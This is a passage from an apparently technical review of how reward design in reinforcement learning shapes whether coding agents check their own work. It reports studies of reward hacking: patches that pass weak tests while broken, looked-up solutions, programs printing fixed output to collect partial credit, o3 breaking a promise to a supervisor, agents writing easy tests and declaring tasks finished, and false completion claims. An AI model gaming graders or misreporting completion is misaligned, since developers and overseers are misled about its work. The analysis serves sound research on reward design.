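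Suppose 30 of every 100 results are faulty, 15 because the list crashes and 15 because the invoice page crashes. The agent can open the list or the invoice page to check it, and either check lowers the reward by 0.05. Each check finds 80% of the faults on its page, and the agent repairs half of those, which makes 6 repairs per 100 rollouts. Repairs to the list raise the average reward by 0.06, so V is +0.01 for opening the list. V is −0.05 for opening the invoice page, because the project's tests miss that crash and repairing it doesn't raise the reward. The developer needs the invoice check more, since the tests would have caught the crash on the list anyway.

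*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) documents a real fault of this kind. Django, a framework for building websites, wraps its output in an object whose flush command should force out any waiting text immediately, but the command had no effect. Two runs with the model Qwen3-Coder-30B produced the same patch, which flushed the output after every write but left the flush command broken. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes again and then checks only whether any flush occurred. The patch passed because the writes had triggered a flush.

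Gao then cleared the record after a write and called flush on its own, and nothing happened. The patch also crashed on output objects that can write but not flush, which had worked before. Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the command properly in two runs and passed the same official test both times. This is one patch for one issue, so it does not show how common such faults are. But if that official test set the reward, an agent would have gained no reward by testing the flush command separately and finding the fault.

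### How grader errors affect training

Graders also reject right work. In the review that produced SWE-bench Verified, annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, as Zeng and colleagues recount. If n is the chance that the grader rejects right work, a repair raises the expected reward from m to 1 − n, and the formula becomes

V = (1 − q)·d·ρ·(1 − m − n) − c

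Statisticians call 1 − m − n Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose verdict is unrelated to the quality of the work.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that J also controls how GRPO learns from right and wrong answers. After comparing each reward with the group's average, GRPO usually divides the difference by the standard deviation σ. Right answers then score J/σ higher than wrong ones on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the reason: subtracting the average removes the reward that the grader would have given to wrong answers anyway. If p is the share of wrong answers and η the learning rate, then in the model of Rad and colleagues p changes at the rate

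−η·(J/σ)·p²·(1 − p)²

As long as J is above 0, wrong answers die out during training, and grader errors only slow this down. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code while flipping some of the rewards at random, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Checking stops being worthwhile at a much higher J, because it uses resources. For the agent above, V is already negative once J falls below about 0.42. Rad and colleagues do not model checks, but the two formulas together imply that a grader can be good enough to teach an agent better answers and still make checking them a net loss. Correcting the reward may help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the two kinds of error with separate rates, and its corrections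 improved GRPO's results with both artificial and real grader errors.

Random grading errors are the milder problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers, using graders with random or consistent errors. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. A grader that always rejected right answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

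A grader that consistently accepted certain wrong answers did lasting damage. When it accepted answers close enough to the right one, the models soon produced such answers almost every time. By about step 50, the grader was passing nearly all wrong answers, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy again levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

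The overall error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting close answers on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results, especially for one of the models.

The miss rate can therefore rise during training, even if the grader stays the same, as the agent moves towards the faults that the grader accepts. As m approaches 1, V approaches −c, because almost all work already earns the full reward and no repair can add to it. Egashira and colleagues mostly prevented the levelling-off by using an accurate grader at one step in ten, but with the word "python" they needed it at every second step.

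These were errors that the experimenters designed. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the ordinary gaps of a public benchmark of short Python problems, with about three tests per problem. One group of runs trained on those tests and another on about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each group consisted of five runs of 400 steps with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set, and a detailed audit classed 47.6% of these as genuinely wrong. (The rest were mostly disputes between the two sets of tests rather than real bugs.)

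Yet the models ended up almost equally good. On problems held out from training, those trained on the larger set had a pass rate 0.2 percentage points higher, and the difference was very unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang limits these conclusions to small models and short training runs. The task was to write a short program in a single response, so the experiment could not show whether weak tests discourage an agent from checking its work.

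A designer may not notice that the miss rate is rising. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the observations available during ordinary training are in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the grader accepts. Reward can rise while correctness falls. They add audits, which give extra information about whether some answers are correct, and use them to correct training. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

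### Passing by shortcuts

Running tests on the finished code also doesn't reveal how the agent produced it. In *The Verification Horizon*, some rollouts passed because the agent had looked up an existing solution instead of working one out. Only 4.3% of the training rollouts retrieved such material, but 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% overall. If this shortcut works, the agent has little reason to test anything, because it can expect to pass without finding or fixing its own mistakes.

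The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each rollout, including commands, opened files and network access, and lowers the reward when it detects a shortcut. Between training rounds, another model reviewed new rollouts and added any shortcuts it found to the monitor's list. On three coding benchmarks, the average share of rollouts that passed by a detected shortcut was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The average share that passed without a detected shortcut was 40.22% without the monitor and 60.53% with it.

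The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, while the share of legitimate passes rose by 20 points. A designer who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. These numbers depend on the monitor, because any shortcut it missed counted as legitimate. The team did not measure whether the model tested its own work more often.

*Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* proposes CapCode, a framework that makes cheating visible in the score by using randomized tests that cap even the best honest program's score below 1. Suppose one test in ten expects a random number that the instructions do not reveal. An honest program passes about 90% of the tests, and one that passes all of them probably obtained the answers in some other way. CapCode detected cheating on several datasets without changing how the models ranked. A matching reward, CapReward, discourages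 the agent from scoring above the cap. This removes the extra reward for copying every expected answer, but an agent that cheats and stays below the cap cannot be detected this way.

### Guessing what the grader tests

The formulas use the grader's true miss rate, but the agent can act only on the rate it has learned to expect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether training increases reward-seeking, their term for a model's sensitivity to what it believes the grader rewards. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

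They trained two copies of each version further, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although they could not complete the task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

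A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. On coding tasks, where the documents concerned harmless style choices, the models also followed the grader's preference more often as training continued, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their work would be graded as this kind of training continued.

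None of these tests measured how thoroughly a model checks its work. Fu, who trains and evaluates coding agents, describes behaviour that would fit. The agents reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task finished as soon as these passed. Fu doesn't say how often this happened.

An agent that does this can also misjudge whether checking will raise its reward. The agent in the earlier example is right 70% of the time, finds 80% of its faults, repairs half of those it finds and loses 0.05 by checking. If it expects the grader to miss 70% of faulty work, it will estimate V at about −0.01 and skip the check. If the grader in fact misses only 10%, V is about +0.06, and skipping the check lowers the agent's expected reward.

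## Credit for partly finished work and for running checks

Many designers give some reward to work that fails, so that an agent that rarely passes every test can still learn. This partial credit lowers the value of verification in one way and can raise it in another. Faulty work already receives some reward, so the agent gains less by finding the fault. But a repair that makes only some of the failing tests pass, which would receive nothing under a pass-fail reward, may now receive something.

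### How partial credit changes the value of a check

The simplest form of partial credit is a flat reward for any work that fails, which has the same effect on V as a grader's miss rate of the same size. With a credit of 0.6, repairing the invoice page raises the reward from 0.6 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. For the agent that is right 70% of the time, finds 80% of its faults, repairs half of those and loses 0.05 by checking, this lowers V from +0.07 to −0.002.

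Whether the sign changes depends on why checking lowers reward. If the designer deducts 0.05 for the extra steps, the deduction stays the same while the gain from repairs shrinks. But if checking lowers reward by 0.05 because it turns 5 successes in every 100 rollouts into failures, and those failures still receive the 0.6, each lost success loses only 0.4 of reward. Then c falls to 0.02 and V is +0.028. In this case the flat credit only compresses all rewards into the range from 0.6 to 1. GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards cancels that compression, so training would be almost unchanged.

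Most designers who give partial credit pay for each test passed. If g is the average rise in the share of tests passed after the check finds a fault, then

V = (1 − q)·d·g − c

Suppose ten tests cover the database job. After finding a fault, the agent typically fixes three of the failing tests, but others depend on a billing service that it cannot edit, so the work never passes all ten. If the reward gives partial credit for each passing test, g is 0.3 and V is +0.022. Under a pass-fail reward, the same repairs add no reward and V is −0.05. Checking is worthwhile for this agent if each fault it finds leads to slightly more than two extra passing tests.

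If the faulty work already passes seven of the ten tests, and the agent's repairs are equally likely to fix the other three or achieve nothing, then g is only 0.15 and V is −0.014, compared with +0.07 under a pass-fail reward. Rewarding each passed test therefore encourages checking when the agent can make progress but not finish, and discourages it when the agent is a single repair away from finishing.

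Partial credit also reduces the loss from false alarms. If an unnecessary edit breaks one test in ten, the agent loses 1 under a pass-fail reward but only 0.1 when each test is scored separately. If a check wrongly flags 20% of correct work and the agent breaks half of what was flagged, partial credit cuts the average loss from 0.07 to 0.007 per rollout. This gives the agent less reason to avoid checking, but also less reason to avoid careless edits.

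### Pay per test in training

Rewarding the share of tests passed should help most on hard problems, because that share usually differs between rollouts even when every rollout in a group fails. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, examined whether this improves the final model. They trained each of three language models to solve programming problems, once with each reward, keeping the other settings the same. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem.

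All three models were trained with GRPO. One was also trained with RLOO, a related method that compares each attempt with the average of the others but does not divide by the spread. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that the trained models solved with a single program and with at least one of 16 programs.

| Model and training method | One program, pass-fail | One program, pay per test | 16 programs, pass-fail | 16 programs, pay per test |
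|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Rewarding programs for each test they passed gave no reliable gain with one program and was about two points worse with 16. It sped up early learning for the DeepSeek model under GRPO, but the lead faded. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO magnifies small differences in test scores when few programs pass every test, because it divides by the spread of the rewards.

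The DeepSeek model also learned to solve nearly the same training problems under both rewards. Of 3,521 problems, both versions solved 2,650 and both failed 774, so they differed on only 97. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, nor did giving credit for each test passed during the first 256 updates and then switching to a pass-fail reward.

In groups where scores differed, 47.2% of the programs scored between 0 and 1, so the scores did carry extra information. But passing more tests often did not mean that a program was closer to being right. In one problem, the program had to compute, for every cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. A brute-force attempt multiplied everything into one enormous integer and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another attempt used a more promising approach but contained a logical error and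 passed fewer tests. Training on these scores pushes the model towards the brute-force method.

To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which no program in the group had passed every test but another model had found a correct solution. They applied a single small training update and checked whether the correct solution became more likely. On average its probability hardly changed, because some programs in a group raised it and others lowered it. A language model also compared the failed programs with the correct solution. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), the update reinforced a program with a fundamentally wrong approach while discouraging one that needed only a small fix.

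The study counted solved problems, not checks, and its models wrote each program in one response. Still, the conflict between test scores and real progress can affect what an agent does after a check. Suppose hard-coding two customer names makes three more tests pass, while rewriting the invoice code makes only one more pass at first. If the agent is rewarded for each passing test, hard-coding earns it more reward. A positive V then means that the agent gains by looking for failing tests, even if its repairs move the code further from working software.

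### Credit for code that merely runs

Some designers give partial credit to programs that don't pass the tests. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, built a system for training models in programming languages with little training text. In a side experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems in Lua and gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. A program that passed all tests still earned 1.

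The model learned to collect the 0.2 reward, which rose faster than the reward from solved problems in both runs. It often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0". On held-out problems from the same source, the two models solved 13.33% and 15.62%, compared with 24.76% for a model trained on the pass-fail reward.

The gap was smaller on a second benchmark, at 18.57% and 20.16% against 23.00%. Part of it could be chance, since two further pass-fail runs with the same main settings scored 19.87% and 21.58%. Chance is less likely to explain the fixed outputs and the large gap on the first set of problems.

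A model might settle on this because a program that prints "0" earns 0.2 almost every time, while a serious attempt earns 1 if it succeeds, 0.2 if it prints the wrong answer and nothing if it crashes. If p is the chance of success and x the chance of a crash, the serious attempt earns less on average whenever p is below x/4. A model whose serious attempts crash half the time would therefore earn more by printing "0" unless it solved at least one problem in eight.

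An agent using this strategy has no reason to test, because it doesn't need a test run to confirm that a program that prints "0" works, and it doesn't intend to repair its answer. The credit also changes which check is attractive to an agent that makes a serious attempt. Starting the customer program once shows whether it crashes and so secures the 0.2. Checking whether the invoices are right takes more work, and repairing a fault found that way adds only 0.8.

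The staged reward in Sijwali and Saha (2026), *SecureCodeRL*, pays much more for the early milestones. A program earns 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything at all. Passing tests adds up to 0.4 more, in proportion to the share passed. (This is the functional part of the reward. A second part lowers the reward if a program that scans code for security problems finds any.)

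Sijwali and Saha chose these stages after examining how models failed. About 60% of failures were wrong outputs, and another 25% were programs that printed nothing, sometimes because the program computed the answer but didn't print it. A pass-fail reward gives such a program the same score as one with invalid syntax. But the stages also give a large reward for producing any output. Leaving aside credit for individual tests, a program that prints a fixed output earns more on average than a serious attempt whenever serious attempts crash more often than they succeed.

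The experiment provides little evidence about whether this happens. It used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested each version on only 20 problems. The version that trained longest wrote valid syntax for 60% of the problems, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, but two other trained versions did so for only 15% and 25%. The best version passed at least one test on only one problem, and the others passed none. Sijwali and Saha call this a pilot and leave a comparison with a pass-fail reward for future work, so it is not yet known whether the stages caused the improvement.

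### Paying more for the last tests

A designer can give some credit for partial progress but reserve most of the reward for finishing. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a grader that runs the tests in order and stops at the first failure. If k of T tests pass before that, the reward is (k/T)². A program that passes only the first five of ten tests gets 0.25, and one that passes only the first nine gets 0.81.

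The next table shows two agents under five reward schemes. Both agents are right 70% of the time, find 80% of their faults and lose 0.05 by checking. The first agent's faulty work passes seven of ten tests, and half of its repairs fix everything while the rest change nothing. The second agent's faulty work passes four of ten tests, and each repair raises that to seven. For both agents, the failing tests come last.

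| Reward for failing work | V, repairs finish the job half the time | V, repairs never finish the job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pass-fail) | +0.070 | −0.050 |
| Flat 0.6 | −0.002 | −0.050 |
| Share of tests passed | −0.014 | +0.022 |
| Staged, as in *SecureCodeRL* | −0.036 | −0.021 |
| Squared share of tests passed | +0.011 | +0.029 |

Only the squared reward makes checking worthwhile for both agents. Completing the repair raises the first agent's reward by 0.51, compared with 0.3 when every test counts equally, and the second agent still gets some reward for its progress. The staged reward gives the first agent the least incentive to check, because work that passes seven tests already receives 0.88.

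These results depend on the starting points. If the second agent's repairs took its work from two passed tests to five, the squared reward would add only 0.21 per fault found, and V would be about zero. The order of the tests matters too. Suppose the work fails the fourth and eighth of ten tests. Repairing only the first fault raises the reward from 0.09 to 0.49, while repairing only the second adds nothing. An agent that cannot see the tests doesn't know which repair will raise the reward, so even an accurate check may add nothing.

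Fu and colleagues compared three rewards by training a version of Qwen3-4B on competition problems. Before training, the model solved 62.65% of one set of LiveCodeBench problems. After training, it solved 64.22% with a pass-fail reward, 68.23% with the unsquared share k/T, and 70.40% with the squared reward. On a later set of problems, it solved 55.36%, 59.86% and 61.57% with the same three rewards, respectively.

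This conflicts with the results of Li and colleagues, who found no lasting benefit from rewarding each test passed. The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Fu and colleagues counted only tests passed before the first failure, and nearly half of their training examples asked the model to improve an earlier attempt instead of starting from scratch. They also used a different base model. Li and colleagues saw an early lead fade, so a comparison that ended before it faded would favour partial credit. There is too little evidence to tell which of these explains the conflicting results.

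The *RefineRL* experiment involves checking more directly than the other coding studies, but a program around the model decides when it happens. The program runs each attempt on the problem's public tests and shows the model any failure. If all the tests pass, it still prompts the model to look for errors. It stops after eight attempts in a row have passed the public tests, or after 16 attempts in total.

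These forced reviews raised the share of problems solved by the version trained on the squared reward from 70.40% to 75.97% on the first set and from 61.57% to 67.82% on the second. The loss from false alarms is small for this kind of task. A single round of review turned a correct program into a faulty one only 0.53% of the time, and repeated reviewing did so for 2.29% of the problems.

These results are much weaker evidence about whether the reward taught the model to check by choice. The average number of rounds fell from 9.26 to 8.66 after training, but it could not have fallen below eight, because the program requires eight passing attempts in a row before it can stop early. Response length rose from about 10,300 tokens to 17,600, and some of the added text may well be checking that the model chose to do, but Fu and colleagues did not count it separately.

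### Rewarding the check itself

Partial credit affects the incentive to check only through the work that checks improve. A designer could also reward the agent directly for checking, by adding a bonus, b, whenever the rollout contains a check. The bonus raises V by b, so a large enough bonus makes checking worthwhile for any agent.

The agent can earn the same bonus with an empty check, such as a test that asserts that 1 equals 1 or a second look at a page it never changed. Such a check finds no faults but takes almost no effort. For the agent that repairs only one in ten of the faults it finds and is graded pass-fail, a real check has a V of −0.026. A bonus of 0.1 raises this to +0.074, but it also raises the V of an empty check from −0.001 to +0.099.

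Raising the bonus doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to a real check and an empty test. The agent prefers the real check only if, without the bonus, running it would earn almost as much as skipping it, or more. An agent that repairs half its faults does prefer the real check, at +0.17 against +0.099 for the empty test, but it would have checked anyway. Rewarding every check instead of once per rollout is worse still, since 50 empty tests would earn almost 5 while a finished job earns 1.

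Narrower bonuses have their own weaknesses. A bonus given only when the final work passes still rewards an empty test if the work was right from the start. A bonus for each fault found and repaired encourages the agent to add faults so it can repair them. A bonus might be useful early in training, when the agent almost never tests and the update has no tests to reinforce. Once real tests appear in the rollouts, some may raise the reward without the bonus, and the designer could remove it. But if empty tests appear first, training will reinforce those.

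### Paying for checks where they help

A more selective reward depends on whether a check is likely to change the answer. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LocalAgent* with a model that decides whether two photographs show the same physical object. The model can answer at once, or mark a suspicious region in each photograph and call a tool that measures how well the regions match. For example, two pairs of earphones may have the same shape and colours but different metal discs. The tool tests a tentative judgement before the model answers, so this is a slightly broader kind of check than a test of finished work.

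Before training, the team ran the base model twice on each example, once without the tool and once with its measurements. They labelled an example as not needing the tool if the model was right without it, and as needing the tool if the model was right only with the measurements. They then relabelled some examples from both groups as uncertain to keep the model from learning too rigid a rule.

The labels determine the reward for using the tool:

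| Label of the example | Model calls the tool | Model answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the tool | Bonus | Penalty |
| Doesn't need the tool | Small penalty | Bonus |
| Uncertain | Smaller bonus | Neither |

A failed, repeated or badly formed call gets the lowest tool reward regardless of the label, which removes the incentive to call the tool again and again. The total reward also includes terms for a correct answer and correct formatting. When the answer is wrong, the tool and formatting terms together can add at most 0.06 and subtract at most 0.12, so the model can't collect a large reward for good tool use that leads to a wrong answer. However, the reward does not depend on whether the model marked a useful region, so an uninformative call can still earn the bonus if the example is labeled as needing the tool.

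Guo and colleagues then varied the reward and counted the calls. Accuracy here is the average over two kinds of question, one about a single pair of photographs and one comparing a photograph with three others.

| Reward | Examples with a tool call | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 12.13% | 80.70% |
| Without the labels | 30.68% | 79.39% |
| No bonus at all on wrong answers | 14.21% | 80.23% |

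Without the labels, the model called the tool two and a half times as often, so the reward did change how often it checked. The extra checks did not improve its answers, and accuracy fell slightly. Raising the caps on wrong answers to 0.10 and 0.20 cut accuracy to 77.1%, and setting both to zero cut it to 79.5%.

The trained model was only slightly better than chance at choosing what to check. On single pairs, it called the tool for only 11.27% of the examples that a baseline model got wrong, and for 6.81% of those the baseline got right. Its overall accuracy was 4.9 points higher than that of a model trained on the same examples without a tool. But on new examples from the same source as its training data, it scored 74.5%, below the untrained model's 82.9%. Most of that loss also appeared in the model trained without a tool, so the reward for tool calls was probably not the main cause.

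### Learning when to stop checking

A reward can also teach a model which facts to look up and when it has enough evidence. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide whether agents that operate a computer through its screen have completed their tasks. The judge is part of the grader, but it faces the same choice as an agent checking its own work. It can give a verdict from the recorded screenshots or send a second model, the probe, to inspect the computer.

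The judge first lists the conditions that the finished task should meet and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It rules the task a failure if any condition is violated and a success only if all are satisfied. Otherwise, it sends the unresolved conditions to the probe, which looks for evidence and reports back. In the tests, the judge could use the probe at most twice.

Suppose the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation. An untrained judge asked the probe to compare the slides one by one and never reached a verdict. The trained judge asked it to look for a slide without notes. The probe found one, which was enough to show that the task was incomplete.

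The training reward has five levels. A correct verdict gets a higher reward if the judge reached it without the probe, and a wrong verdict gets a larger penalty if the judge didn't use the probe. The reward is lowest when the judge fails to reach a valid verdict. The judge has to learn from one attempt at each finished task, because the probe's actions may alter the computer and a rerun of the agent might end differently. The designers therefore could not compare attempts with and without the probe on the same task, as GRPO would, and instead made the reward depend on whether the judge used the probe.

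In an invented example, a correct verdict earns 1 without the probe and 0.8 with it, while a wrong verdict loses 1 without the probe and 0.6 with it. If the probe makes the judge right 90% of the time, using it earns 0.66 on average, so the judge should answer directly only if it is at least 83% sure. But the lower penalty after probing also slightly rewards checking itself, even when the check is uninformative. A judge that is 60% sure earns 0.20 on average by answering directly, and 0.24 by running a useless probe and then giving the same answer. Useless checks earn more than answering directly whenever the judge is less than two-thirds sure.

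However, the trained judge did not become wasteful. Its probe used 47.6–59.8% fewer tokens than that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, which received instructions and examples but no such training. Across three sets of desktop, mobile and web tasks, the trained judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the true outcome 74.08% of the time, compared with 68.72% for GPT-5.4 and 69.58% for the same 4-billion-parameter model without training. Before reinforcement learning, the judge had studied successful inspections by another large model, so the comparison with the untrained version measures the combined effect of both training stages.

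A better judge can in turn make checking its own work more worthwhile for the agent. If the judge passed faulty work as often as it rejected correct work, training would raise its Youden's index from about 0.39 to 0.48. Under a pass-fail reward, checking is worthwhile for the agent that repairs half its faults only if the index is above about 0.42. Training the judge would therefore move that agent's V from slightly below zero to slightly above it, without any bonus for checking.

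## Credit for abstaining or reporting incomplete work

Under a pass-fail reward, an agent that honestly reports a fault it cannot repair gets 0, the same as if it falsely claimed that the job was done. A designer can change this by giving some credit for the honest report. Most research on such credit is about models that answer questions, where the honest alternative to guessing is to abstain.

### Why guessing pays under pass-fail grading

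Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that abstaining is never the best response when a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. At least one possible answer is right, so whatever the model believes, it must assign some answer a probability above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score above 0, while abstaining always scores 0. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

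An agent's task may be impossible. No submission can then pass an accurate grader, so a false claim of success and an honest report of incomplete work both earn 0. If the grader misses some faults, the false claim earns more on average.

The argument first appeared in a preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which also examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give it less credit than an answer with factual errors. SWE-bench, for example, gives the same score to a wrong patch and to an admission that the model doesn't know how to fix the issue.

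Such scores can rank a model that guesses above one that makes far fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. When the instructions said that only right answers earned credit and told the model to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%.

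### How sure to be before answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ·(1 − p)

This is above 0 only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections in automatic recognition. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses 3 points and to 90% if it loses 9.

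A designer can set the same threshold by giving credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns A and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer when its probability of being right, p, is above A. A credit of 0.75 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 3 for wrong answers. With both a credit A and a penalty λ, the threshold is (A + λ)/(1 + λ). The two schemes stop being equivalent if the designer also deducts a fixed amount for each check. A penalty of 1 and a credit of 0.5 set the same threshold, but the penalty makes the gap between a right and a wrong answer twice as large, so a deduction of 0.05 per check matters half as much under the penalty.

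The rule assumes that the model knows p and acts on it. Kalai and colleagues stated several thresholds to four leading models, and in all cases but one the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at the thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found an even weaker response when they told 11 models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically still abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, which may explain why their results differ. In both, telling the models how they would be scored did not lead them to maximise their scores.

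### From answering to checking

A model asked a question can answer or abstain. An agent that has finished a task can also check its work before choosing whether to report it as complete. If the agent gets credit for an honest report, finding a problem is useful even when the agent can't fix it.

Take the agent from the earlier comparison of six reward schemes, with q = 0.7, d = 0.8, c = 0.05 and no false alarms, but with a repair chance ρ of 0. The grader catches every fault and imposes no penalty, so a false completion claim earns 0. Any report of incomplete work earns A, even if the work is in fact right. The agent has three sensible policies:

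- Claiming completion without checking earns q, which is 0.7.
- Reporting the job as incomplete without checking earns A.
- Checking, then claiming completion after a pass and reporting a fault after a failure, earns q + (1 − q)·d·A − c, which is 0.65 + 0.24·A.

Checking earns more than an unchecked claim if 0.65 + 0.24·A is above 0.7, so A must be above about 0.21, the same gain per fault that checking needed in the earlier comparison. Checking earns more than an unchecked report if 0.65 + 0.24·A is above A, so A must be below 0.65/0.76, or about 0.86. Above that, a report of failure earns so much that the agent does better to collect it every time. In general, checking pays when

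c/((1 − q)·d) < A < (q − c)/(1 − (1 − q)·d)

| Credit A | Claim unchecked | Report unchecked | Check first | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.674 | Claim |
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.722 | Check |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.770 | Check |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.818 | Check |
| 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.842 | Check |
| 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.866 | Report |

Checking raises the expected reward most, by 0.118, when the credit for reporting incomplete work is 0.7. At that credit, an agent that doesn't check would expect the same reward whether it claimed success or reported the work as incomplete. If the deduction for checking were more than 0.168, checking wouldn't be worthwhile at any credit.

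Over 100 jobs, the developer receives 30 false claims of completion if the agent claims success without checking its work, and 6 if it checks first. If the agent instead reports every job as incomplete without checking, the developer receives no false claims of completion, but the agent describes 70 sound pieces of work as unfinished.

False alarms narrow the range of credits that make checking worthwhile for the agent, mostly by raising the lower limit. If the check wrongly flags 10% of correct work and the agent reports every flagged job as incomplete, the range is about 0.39 to 0.84.

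The range also shifts with task difficulty, which is a problem for a designer who sets one credit for a whole training set. With a credit of 0.5 and the original check, checking earns the agent the most reward on tasks where its work is right between 25% and 87.5% of the time. On easier tasks the agent earns more by claiming completion without checking, and on harder ones by reporting failure without checking.

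In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the same check lowered the average score under one scoring rule and raised it under another. A program had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program submitted the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the average score per question without and with this check. The instructions mentioned neither scoring rule, so each row shows the same answers scored under both rules.

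| Model | Wrong answers earn 0: without, with check | Wrong answers lose 1: without, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 |

When abstaining earned no more than a wrong answer, the check lowered every score because some of the withheld answers were right. The check raised every score when a wrong answer lost 1 point. In a further test, the instructions stated that there was no penalty, and the program had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Scores then rose by 0.01 or 0.02. Without credit for abstaining, the second answer helped only because it could replace a wrong first answer. These scores don't account for the computation that the extra answers required. The models also did not choose whether to check, since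 the program ran the check every time.

### What models learn when abstaining earns credit

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with GRPO under two rewards. Both rewards gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the two-valued reward also gave −1 for abstaining, while the three-valued reward gave 0. Under the three-valued reward, a model should therefore answer if it is more than 50% sure.

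GRPO compares the responses in a group with each other, so adding a third reward value changes what the model learns. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score −1 under the two-valued reward, and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-valued reward, the abstentions score above the group's average and become more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, the abstentions score below average and become less likely. Wei and colleagues observed both trends during training.

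The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions. In half of the tests, the model also received documents from a search.

| Model | Documents | Two-valued: right, wrong | Three-valued: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 28.6%, 70.6% | 18.6%, 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | No | 36.7%, 63.3% | 31.0%, 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 47.9%, 50.1% | 37.6%, 14.6% |
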